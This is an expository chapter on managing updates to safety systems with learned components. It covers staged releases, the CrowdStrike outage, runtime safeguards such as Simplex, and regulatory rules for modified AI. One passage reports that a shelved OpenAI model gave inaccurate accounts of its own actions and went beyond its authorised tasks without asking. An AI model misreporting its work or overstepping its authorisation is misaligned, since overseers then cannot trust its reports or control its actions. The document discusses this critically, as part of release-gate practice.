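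The threshold changed because the new detector gives slightly lower scores to everyone, so a technician has to install the new weights and the new threshold together.

The longer test suite creates extra work, because the engineers also have to run release 14 on the 300 new encounters. Otherwise they can't tell whether a failure in release 15 is a regression or an old weakness that earlier tests didn't cover.

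### The cost of keeping a baseline valid

Keeping these records takes little work compared with the testing that a change can require. Adelard expects any change to the training inputs to require complete revalidation of the model. Changes to other components, or to the place where the system operates, can also make the existing training and test data unsuitable. Adelard therefore wants operators to decide in advance how they will notice such changes, and warns that the upkeep may be feasible only where they expect very few changes.

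Suppose a full revalidation of the truck takes four weeks. The manufacturer releases four detectors a year, and the camera's maker releases six software updates. If each of the ten changes needs its own revalidation, the work takes 40 weeks a year. The manufacturer can reduce this by pinning the camera's software, which means staying on one named version until it chooses to adopt another. If it adopts the latest camera software together with each new detector, it needs four revalidations a year, which take 16 weeks.

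The drawback is that a security fix for the camera could wait about 13 weeks, the gap between one detector and the next. The IET recommends applying security patches regularly, but in line with the policy on assuring the system again after a change. The manufacturer could do both by preparing a shorter set of tests for urgent fixes. It should choose those tests before an emergency, because people in a hurry might leave some out.

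Adelard's warning is most persuasive for a nuclear plant, where revalidation is slow and conditions are fairly stable. A busy warehouse changes too often for a manufacturer to avoid updates, so the manufacturer has to make each update easier to check and less harmful if the checks miss a fault.

### Stages of a release

A staged release exposes a few machines to a new version before the rest. On the truck it could go as follows:

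| Stage | What happens | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline gate | The new detector has to pass the stored tests | Known weaknesses and broken safety limits | Anything the tests leave out |
| Shadow running | The new detector receives live images while the old one controls the truck | Disagreements on current images, crashes and slow processing | The results of acting on its output |
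| Small share of use | Two of the 50 trucks use the new detector | Common faults and effects on people nearby | Rare faults and conditions at other sites |
| Waiting period | No more trucks change for several weeks | Faults that build up, such as a disk filling with logs | Anything that takes longer than the wait |
| Full release | The other trucks change in groups | Faults peculiar to one site or to a large fleet | Anything too rare to appear before the last group changes |
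| Monitoring | Engineers watch the whole fleet | Drift and rarer faults | Failures that leave no record |
| Return to the old version | The trucks go back to release 14 | Nothing new, but it limits how long a fault lasts | Harm that has already happened |

### The offline gate

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a way to test changes to language model features in products such as clinical research software. Engineers keep a frozen regression suite, a compact set of tests that covers the main tasks and every important failure seen so far. The suite runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the document ranking method or a large part of the document collection changes. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and increased bias, but don't require identical wording. The team then accepts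 the change or reverts it.

Zhou also wants testers to keep looking for new ways to make the model fail and to add what they find as regression tests. The test suite therefore stays fixed only until its next version, and it needs its own entry in the baseline. The proposal is based on earlier research and Zhou's experience with a help assistant in a clinical research platform, so the design is reasonable but still needs a trial with measured results.

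Chishti and colleagues describe how customers who depend on a supplier's model can screen its updates. The customer writes a production contract, a list of measurable rules for the model's behaviour, and then groups its tests by risk. A compatibility gate blocks an update if any group breaks its rule. In their example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured data must always be in the right format, and the security tests must find no violations.

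A small trial of seven Claude models ran each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and for checking users' identities stayed stable between versions, but output for tasks that required structured data varied more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in information that the prompt did not call for. These results support testing each kind of task separately, but the trial was too small to set reliable limits. A model that succeeds 80% of the time will pass five runs in a row about 33% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 95% of the time, a customer needs 59 independent runs without a failure.

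The gate also depends on the old version still being available. If the supplier has replaced the model without telling anyone, the new version is already answering requests when the tests run. A failed test can then alert the customer, who has to change its prompts or process, or switch to a fallback.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

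The new model was better in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. A model that persists for longer may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. OpenAI could have decided that the improvement outweighed the losses, but it treated honesty and staying within authorisation as requirements. It applied the release gate more strictly than in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

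The public evidence comes mainly from a *Wall Street Journal* report and Jain's statements. Without test scores, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set the passing standard before it saw the results. OpenAI plans to keep the base model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The retrained model will be a new version and will also have to pass the gate.

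When a model can act on the outside world, engineers have to contain it before they start testing, because a release gate doesn't protect anyone during the tests. Asianet Newsable also reports that, earlier in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise.

### Shadow running

The offline gate uses stored cases, so a new detector can pass it and still fail in this week's lighting. In shadow running, both versions process the live images, but only the old one controls the truck. The engineers can count how often the two versions disagree and use that count to get the bound described earlier on the new version's failures. Zhou recommends the same arrangement for high-risk uses of language models, where the software records the new model's answers but nobody acts on them.

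The shadow version needs its own computing capacity. If both detectors share a processor that can handle ten images a second, each may get only five. The old detector would then react more slowly, making the truck less safe during the test.

Shadow running is harder for a language model that uses tools, because the shadow version must not actually send emails or delete files. Engineers can block these actions, but then they have to invent the tool's replies, and everything the model does next depends on those replies. Shadow running works best for components like the detector, which only report what they find.

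### A small share of use

Two trucks now start to use release 15. Suppose it has a fault that appears in one encounter in 10,000, and each truck meets 100 people a day. In 25 days, the two trucks have 5,000 encounters. The probability that the fault never appears is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

The trial misses the fault about 61% of the time. Adding trucks in groups improves the odds:

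| Group | Total encounters so far | Chance that the fault has not appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trucks for 25 days | 5,000 | 61% |
| 10 trucks for the next 15 days | 20,000 | 14% |
| All 50 trucks for a further week | 55,000 | 0.4% |

After full release, the fault will appear about once every two days across the fleet, so it will probably show up within a week, but by then every site will be exposed.

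These figures assume that somebody notices the fault the first time it appears. If the engineers recognise only half the cases, the chance of missing it in the two-truck trial rises to 78%.

Small trials are much better at limiting the harm from common faults. If release 15 fails in one encounter in 100, the two trucks will fail about twice on the first day, whereas the whole fleet would have failed about 50 times.

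An increase in a familiar failure is harder to spot than a new kind of failure. Suppose the old detector makes the truck slow too late in one encounter in 1,000, and release 15 doubles that rate. In 5,000 encounters, the engineers should expect ten late responses instead of five. If they stop the trial at ten or more, they will stop a harmless release about 3% of the time, but they will approve the worse one 46% of the time. They can do better by measuring how late each response was, since half-second delays that happen every day provide more information than rare near misses.

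The choice of trucks matters as well as the number. Two trucks in the manufacturer's own tidy warehouse might never encounter a crouching person. Zhou recommends deciding before a limited release which results will stop it. Otherwise, a team that wants to finish can explain away each bad result as it arrives.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that companies install on their computers. On 19 July 2024, an update to it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's news story *CrowdStrike*. Many got stuck restarting over and over. The crashed devices were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines in hospitals and airlines.

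CrowdStrike already released part of its product in stages. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the main program, including its AI models, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for were released faster, without stages, because attackers' methods change quickly. Customers could not delay these files. The faulty update was one of them, and it contained hand-written patterns that had nothing to do with the AI models.

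CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the fault got through:

1. In February, a new version of the program defined a type of pattern with 21 inputs, but another part of the program supplied only 20.
2. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases. In all of them, the 21st input had a wildcard, a setting that accepts any value, so the program never tried to read it.
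3. Four sets of patterns went to customers in March and April. They also used the wildcard and worked normally.
4. On 19 July, a new set required a specific value for the 21st input.
5. The program that checks new patterns assumed that all 21 inputs existed, and approved it.
6. Customers' computers tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

The four earlier releases were poor evidence, even though they ran on very many machines. None of them used the faulty part of the program, so they could not have revealed the fault however long they ran. The calculation for the two trucks would have been badly misleading here, because it assumes that later uses resemble the trial.

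But a trial release of the July update would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to a random 1% of the machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed, and a correction is little help to a machine that can't stay on long enough to receive it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97% of Windows machines were back online on 24 July and about 99%, roughly the normal level, on 29 July.

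The company now releases these files in stages, starting with a small group and waiting for data before moving to larger ones. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. A computer remains open to an attack until it receives the pattern that describes it, but in July 2024 an hour's delay would have done much less harm than the faulty release did.

Makers of AI products can leave the same gap if they release new models in stages but new prompts or thresholds all at once. After trouble with a short instruction, Anthropic promised to release some changes to Claude Code gradually, which is one way to close the gap. A manufacturer that follows the baseline can apply the same stages to every entry that affects behaviour, whichever department owns it.

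### Monitoring after full release

With all 50 trucks on release 15, the fleet has 5,000 encounters a day, and rare faults begin to appear. But the detector logs only the people it finds, so when it misses someone, the log looks the same as if the aisle were empty.

The engineers therefore need another record, such as how often the laser scanner stops the truck when the detector has reported nobody. If the rate rises from five to eight stops per 1,000 encounters after the update, the detector may be missing more people, or somebody may have started leaving pallets in the aisle. A person has to look at the recordings to find out. This record is also incomplete, because a worker who jumps out of the way may never come close enough to trigger the scanner.

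Monitoring has to continue between releases. Badagi and colleagues recommend running tests continuously, since a supplier can change a hosted model without the customer's knowledge. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that the system would still pass it months later.

### When going back fails

Going back works best when it is quick. Suppose release 15 fails in one encounter in 500. If every truck keeps release 14 in its memory, the whole fleet can go back to it with one restart. If technicians have to visit the trucks and can restore ten at the end of each day, the fleet will have about 30 more failures before they finish.

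Sometimes the old version cannot use data written by the new one. Suppose release 14 stores the truck's stopping distance in centimetres and release 15 stores it in metres. If engineers then go back to release 14, the truck reads a stored 3 as three centimetres and brakes far too late. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the old format until they are sure of the new release, or by labelling every number with its unit. They should also test going back before they need to do it. CrowdStrike added such tests to its plans after the outage.

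Other components may have adapted too. In the earlier example, the detector read 2 metres short and the speed controller added the 2 metres back. If a later release corrects both and the manufacturer then restores only the old controller, the truck again slows 2 metres too late. Restoring the complete baseline avoids this, provided the baseline includes the controller.

A baseline doesn't record how workers behave around the truck. If release 15 is better at finding crouching people, staff who pick goods from low shelves may stop looking up when a truck approaches. If they do, returning to release 14 leaves them in more danger than they were before the update, even though the truck behaves as it did then. The manufacturer therefore has to tell them about the change.

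The old version may also be gone or unusable. A supplier may have shut down a hosted model, or the manufacturer may have switched to a type of camera the old detector was not trained on. A customer who relies on going back has to check the old model's retirement date before each release and keep a tested alternative.

A security flaw can also rule out going back to an earlier release. If release 14 has a flaw that lets an intruder take control, reinstalling it brings the flaw back, and a truck that refuses outdated software for this reason will reject it. The manufacturer can instead combine the old detector with the corrected software as release 16. This is often the best choice, but nobody has tested release 16 as a whole, so it has to go through the gate like any other release.

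The IET warns that maintenance must not leave a system unusable or in a state that engineers cannot assure again, because the safety function would then be unavailable. This could happen if release 15 misses too many people, release 14 is open to attack and release 16 is not yet fully tested. Until release 16 is fully tested, the trucks need a way to work that does not depend on the detector, such as moving at walking pace everywhere.

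## Limiting what a changed component can cause

A bad release of the detector does much less harm if the trucks can protect people without relying on it. Engineers can design for this from the start by basing the claim of safety integrity on a safeguard, a separate and usually simpler function that limits what the learned component can cause. They can then update the detector without changing the safeguard, so the safeguard's existing test results stay valid. The manufacturer still has to check each new detector, but no longer has to prove that it almost never fails.

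### Limits on outputs

The simplest safeguard is a rule that restricts what a learned component can output. For example, suppose the truck, moving at 2 metres per second, needs 1 metre to brake on a dry floor and 2 metres on an oily one. Engineers could make the speed controller replace any learned estimate of stopping distance below 1 metre with 1 metre. The truck would then never act on an estimate of 10 centimetres, however badly a later version of the component went wrong.

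An estimate of 1.2 metres on an oily floor would still get through. Raising the minimum to 2 metres would catch it, but then the truck would always brake as if the floor were oily, and the learned estimate would be almost useless. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make the general point in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that an output monitor discards whatever its rules don't allow, even if the AI has found something better than the rules.

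No such rule would help with the detector, because the correct output for most images is an empty list of people, and a rule can't distinguish a correct empty list from one that should have included someone.

Myklebust and colleagues present a design, adapted from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, that combines output limits with a backup. A supervisor checks whether the AI's outputs are within a safe range and can switch control to a person or to a simple program that may do little more than bring the system to a safe state. They suggest using a human supervisor, with separate components to monitor the AI and to retrain it.

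### A separate protective function

Because the truck's laser scanner doesn't use the detector's output, it works the same way with any detector, including versions that nobody has trained yet. Nuclear plants have separate systems that shut down the reactor, and railway signals change to "stop" when certain faults occur.

Winther and Fredriksen show how to add AI to a plant that already has a separate safety function. Engineers keep the old controller and install the AI beside it. In every control cycle, a monitor selects which of the two controls the plant. If the plant drifts towards an unsafe state under the AI's control, the old controller takes over, ideally before the safety function has to act. Because the monitor checks the plant's state and not the AI's outputs, the AI can use unusual methods and even keep learning in service. The engineers have to show that neither the AI nor the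 monitor can interfere with the safety function.

Without a separate safety function, the monitor and the old controller have to keep the plant safe by themselves. According to Winther and Fredriksen, the engineers then need to establish that:

- the monitor notices trouble and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe
- the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail

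### Handing control to a simpler program

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. It was originally designed for changing software safely and had nothing to do with AI. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory manager who refused an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production.

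Duplicate computers don't solve this problem. If three computers vote and engineers upgrade one, the other two outvote it, so the upgrade has no effect. If engineers upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when a bug in the new version makes them wrong.

Simplex instead allows the programs to behave differently as long as each keeps the equipment they control within agreed limits. A new program first receives live data while the old one stays in control, much as in shadow running. If the new program breaks the limits after taking over, a trusted program can replace it. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance an upside-down pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They report that the changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

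Suppose a learned program chose the truck's speed. Ten times a second, a monitor would check whether a simple braking program could still stop the truck:

distance needed = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, including the time between checks, and a is the deceleration on an oily floor. With v = 2 metres per second, t = 0.6 seconds and a = 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs 3.2 metres to stop. If anything is within that distance, the braking program takes over. The formula does not depend on the learned program, so it also applies to that program's next version.

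But the next version might drive faster. At 3 metres per second the truck needs 6.3 metres to stop, and if the scanner is reliable only to 5 metres, the monitor will act too late. The engineers have to cap the speed at about 2.6 metres per second or fit a better scanner.

ASTM's standard F3269 applies the same idea to aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in their paper *ASTM F3269* that every condition in which the complex function may operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the engineers must add it or forbid the function from operating in that condition. The safeguard's parts must also meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed.

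ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) aims to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. The approach is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for learned systems because engineers cannot yet fully verify realistic ones.

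### A fighter jet under AI control

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test control systems, shows how much faster a team can make changes with a safeguard in place. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. According to the aviation publication The Air Current, this system dates from the late 1990s and did not change in 2022, when upgrades allowed the aircraft to run machine-learning models.

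Less than a year after installing AI agents, the team was flying them in dogfights against crewed F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, without safety problems. DefenseScoop reports that in later tests the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights.

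These results are good evidence that an unchanged safeguard can make updates faster. They are weaker evidence of safety, because 21 flights without an accident would support only the claim that the chance of an accident is below 13% per flight. Confidence in safety has to come mostly from the safety trips' design and long record. The Air Current notes that the AI had control only under tightly constrained conditions.

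### What a safeguard needs

A safeguard has to be independent of the component it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against checking an AI's actions against the AI's own perception of its surroundings. If the AI has missed a pedestrian, the check will miss the pedestrian too. The truck's scanner avoids this problem because it doesn't use the camera.

Shared power or software can also undermine the safeguard's independence. Suppose the new detector runs on a faster processor that draws more current. When the processor is busy, the voltage drops and the scanner restarts, leaving the truck unprotected for several seconds. Or the detector might send so much data over a shared network that the stop command arrives late. Even if engineers don't change the safeguard during an update, they still have to check everything that connects it to the new component.

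A second scanner of the same kind would have the same software faults, just as a second copy of the detector would. According to *GURU* (2026), which cites experience in the nuclear industry, such shared faults are the main reason identical systems fail together, and the usual defence is to use different designs. But even different designs may fail together because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, some situations are difficult for both.

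The system must also be able to reach a safe state in time. The truck needs 3.2 metres to stop, so if a worker steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres ahead, it cannot stop before reaching her, even if the scanner detects her immediately. The manufacturer would have to make the truck slow down before every blind corner.

Finally, engineers must be able to write the limit down. This is easy for a minimum distance, or for a boundary that a drone must not cross. Sometimes they can redesign the task so that the limit is easier to write down. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't need to recognise other road users.

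A good limit often requires no classification. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A safeguard that stops for any object doesn't have this problem. If a vehicle had to stop for people but drive through loose plastic sheeting, the safeguard would itself probably need a learned component.

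### When there is no simple safe state

An aircraft can't stop in mid-flight, so one solution is a safe manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which makes an aircraft roll and pull up to keep it from flying into the ground. Afterwards, somebody or something still has to fly the aircraft. In one of the designs that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a recovery function can take over from a learned autopilot, and a human pilot can take over from both. For an uncrewed cargo aircraft, they describe a safeguard that ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. This is acceptable only because the aircraft flies over unpopulated land.

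The more a backup has to do, the harder it is to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. Its case studies include groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands, and the team proved that the checks would prevent collisions. Checking during operation makes the design much more flexible, but the checking programs become the part that engineers must get right.

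A medical decision aid is even harder to limit. Suppose a model recommends doses of a blood thinner. Too much can cause bleeding and too little can allow clots, so no dose, including zero, is safe for every patient. Engineers can set a maximum dose, but they can't write a rule that catches every dose that would suit most patients but harm the patient being treated.

A doctor can provide a further check, but it isn't independent if she sees the model's recommendation before deciding. Suppose the model recommends a wrong dose for 5% of patients, and she catches 90% of these errors because they are obvious. Wrong doses then reach 0.5% of patients. An update reduces the model's error rate to 2%, but the errors now look more plausible, so she catches only half and wrong doses reach 1% of patients. The safety claim for an aid like this has to rest partly on the model, so an update needs much more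 reassessment than it would on the truck.

### More demands on the same safeguard

Even an ideal safeguard can provide less protection after an update to something else. Consider a truck in an automated cold store that people enter only for repairs. It meets somebody about ten times a year. Each person the detector misses is a demand on the stop function, which fails once in 1,000 demands. The hazard rate, the number of times a year that the truck fails to stop for a person, is the number of demands multiplied by that probability:

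| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| People the detector misses | 2% | 10% |
| Demands on the stop function | 0.2 a year | 1 a year |
| Probability that the stop function fails | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Hazard rate | 0.0002 a year | 0.001 a year |

The update makes the hazard five times as frequent, even though the stop function hasn't changed and its test results are the same. In a fleet of 50 such trucks, a failure to stop would happen about once every 20 years instead of once a century. To bring the rate back to 0.0002, the stop function would have to fail only once in 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3 instead of SIL 2.

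Waiting for evidence from service would be a poor way to discover this, because the new detector has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding all ten people in the truck's first year. The manufacturer therefore has to set a limit on the detector's misses and test every version against it.

The detector still needs far fewer tests with a safeguard than without one. Suppose the risk assessment allows a hazard rate of 0.001 a year. With the stop function, the detector may then miss up to 10% of people, and checking that limit takes only the 29 tests worked out earlier. Without the stop function, it could miss at most one person in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 tests to check.

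#### When demands become frequent

If an update raised demands above one a year, IEC 61508 would require the engineers to switch to its other measure, dangerous failures per hour, which could change the level they can claim.

Suppose the only thing that can fail is a brake valve, which fails dangerously 0.024 times a year. A monthly test finds the fault after half a month on average, so the valve is out of action for 0.024/24, or 0.001, of the time. This is the failure probability in the table, and it meets SIL 2. But 0.024 failures a year is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which meets only SIL 1.

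The second measure is needed because the multiplication gives too high a figure when demands are frequent. With 100 demands a year, it would give 0.1 failures to stop a year, which is four times the rate at which the valve breaks. The true figure would be lower because somebody would usually discover the broken valve at the next demand and have it repaired.

#### People whom both sensors miss

The multiplication also assumes that the scanner is as reliable with people the detector misses as with everyone else. Suppose one in 20 of the people the old detector misses is somewhere the scanner can't detect them, such as on a raised step above its beam. The hazard rate is then about 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01 a year, 50 times the figure in the table. An updated detector could cause this without missing more people in total, if it missed more people on steps and fewer elsewhere. The manufacturer therefore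 has to test the detector separately on people the scanner might miss.

### Needless stops

An update can also make a safeguard act when nobody is in danger. Suppose the new version is better at recognising pallets, so the truck drives closer to them. The scanner can't tell a pallet from a person, so it now stops the truck 30 times a shift instead of once. If each stop takes two minutes to clear, the truck loses an hour a shift. To catch up, the supervisor starts bypassing the scanner for the last tenth of every shift.

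If people are as likely to enter the cold store then as at any other time, the stop function now fails on about 10% of demands. Even if the new detector halved the demands to 0.1 a year, the hazard rate would be about 0.01 a year, 50 times as high as before the update. Similarly, staff at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because of spurious alerts.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers must design the layers of protection together, since the main system has to avoid manoeuvres that would trigger an emergency stop. They recommend a layer in between, like the limitation system in many nuclear plants. That system intervenes early to keep the reactor within safe limits and running, which makes an expensive emergency shutdown less likely. A middle layer could slow the truck near any object, so that the scanner would rarely have to stop it. This would reduce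 both kinds of trouble but add another component.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen argue that engineers focus too much on making AI safe when they could often use it safely instead. Requiring the AI itself to be safe limits which models engineers can choose, and still leaves them without enough evidence that the most capable ones are safe. If a conventional function keeps the system safe, the AI's errors will mostly cause unnecessary interventions. They regard this as a reliability problem, which usually needs less rigorous assurance than a safety problem.

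They give the example of a car with learned cruise control. If its collision avoidance uses radar or laser sensors and simple rules, the cruise control doesn't have to be safe by itself. The truck follows the same plan, so it needed 29 tests instead of 30,000.

Their argument is weaker where simple sensors can't recognise the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which cars' automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A learned safeguard might recognise such dangers earlier, but engineers would then have to justify trusting that model too. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such systems need both approaches, although they prefer to trust the AI as little as possible. Winther and Fredriksen also accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving.

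Reliability and safety are also harder to separate in practice than the paper suggests. It leaves out interactions between people and AI, but the supervisor who bypasses the scanner turns a reliability problem into a safety problem. The increase in demands does the same even when nobody breaks a rule. Using AI safely therefore still requires limits on how often it fails, though these can be much looser than the limits for a safety function.

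### Keeping the safeguard up to date

A safeguard adds sensors, software and connections to a system that the IET already worries is too complex. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that runtime checks and the actions they trigger can introduce failures and hazards. For example, a truck that brakes suddenly for a paper bag could drop its load on somebody.

The safeguard also has to change when the system around it does. Suppose the warehouse starts handling heavier pallets, and the truck's deceleration on an oily floor falls from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared. By the formula above, a truck travelling at 2 metres per second now needs 3.7 metres to stop instead of 3.2. If nobody updates the setting, the truck will start to brake half a metre too late. An engineer who thinks of the safeguard as the part that never changes may be especially likely to overlook the update.

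But conventional change control still works for this formula, as it does for the speed controller. The extra part makes the truck more complex, and the manufacturer has to maintain it for as long as the truck is in use. In return, the strictest part of the safety claim depends on software that engineers can trace.

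## When rules require a changed system to be assessed again

The manufacturer's engineers can retest a retrained detector whenever they want, but if an outside body approved the original truck, the law may also require a new approval. The rules have to specify when. Requiring one for every small update could delay a fix for missed workers by months, while never requiring one would soon leave the original approval applying to a version that nobody uses any more. The modification procedure in IEC 61508 covers how engineers should handle a change, but not when a legal approval stops being valid.

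Under most of the rules, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment and whether it affects safety. When a system has a learned component, nobody can reliably tell whether a change affects safety before testing it. Manufacturers and regulators are therefore tempted to settle as much as possible in the original assessment.

### Planned changes to US medical devices

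The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most riskier medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change can require a new submission. For software that uses AI, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the agency reviews them together. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a further submission for each one. The agency first finalised this guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

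A plan has three parts. The right-hand column imagines one for the truck's detector, which the FDA does not regulate:

| Part | What it contains | For the truck's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining the same design on more pictures from the same camera |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, and what counts as a pass | The detector must find at least 95% of people overall and 90% of crouching people, in pictures kept out of training |
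| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | Fewer misses in winter, but possible losses with other clothing |

Under this plan the manufacturer could not release the retrained detector described earlier, because it misses too many crouching people.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan gives no blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, be put to new uses, or have its model replaced without restriction.

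Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, is an authorised device with a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker updated Fibresolve. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The maker also had to compare the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients and show that it was not inferior, which normally means not worse by more than an agreed margin.

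As with repeated fine-tuning, comparing each version only with the previous one can allow a slow decline. Suppose the truck's plan let each new detector be up to 2 percentage points worse than the last at finding crouching people. Five updates could then lower the detection rate from 95% to 85% while passing every comparison. A fixed minimum of 90% would stop the decline at the third update, when the rate would fall to 89%.

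The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*. The paper notes that manufacturers generally lock the models once they are on the market, and that even a change within an approved plan needs controlled validation. It adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of performance, because nobody is required to report such a loss. A plan makes it easier to retrain a declining model, but only after someone has noticed the decline.

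### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and safety components in certain products. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that meets both of these conditions:

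1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the two rules differ in how much they specify. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. A provider might write only "periodic retraining on new data", or it might name the data source and set a minimum result for every group. If authorities accepted the first description, it would exempt almost any retraining.

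Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for providers. He tests the definition on an invented retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Other changes are harder to classify:

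- The retailer retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The personnel department lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The lower score does not change the code or training data, but it may still change the risk, as a different detection threshold would on the truck. Schnurr suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as they have for software in medical devices. His paper is part of a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules, though the sponsors are not responsible for its content.

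Under the Blue Guide, the general guide to EU product law, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This could save work when the truck's speed controller changes, but much less when its detector is retrained, because of entanglement.

#### Systems that depend on each other

Schnurr also describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another watches patients afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those with a high estimate. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. It declared this kind of update in advance, but the alarm system's settings were based on the old estimates, so the alarm system may now miss patients who are getting worse.

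Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, because the first stayed within its plan and the second changed nothing. When the truck had a similar problem with its distance readings, one manufacturer could correct both parts together. In the hospital, the risk comes from how the systems work in combination, but the conformity assessments cover each system separately.

#### Dates and older systems

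The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to Schnurr, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

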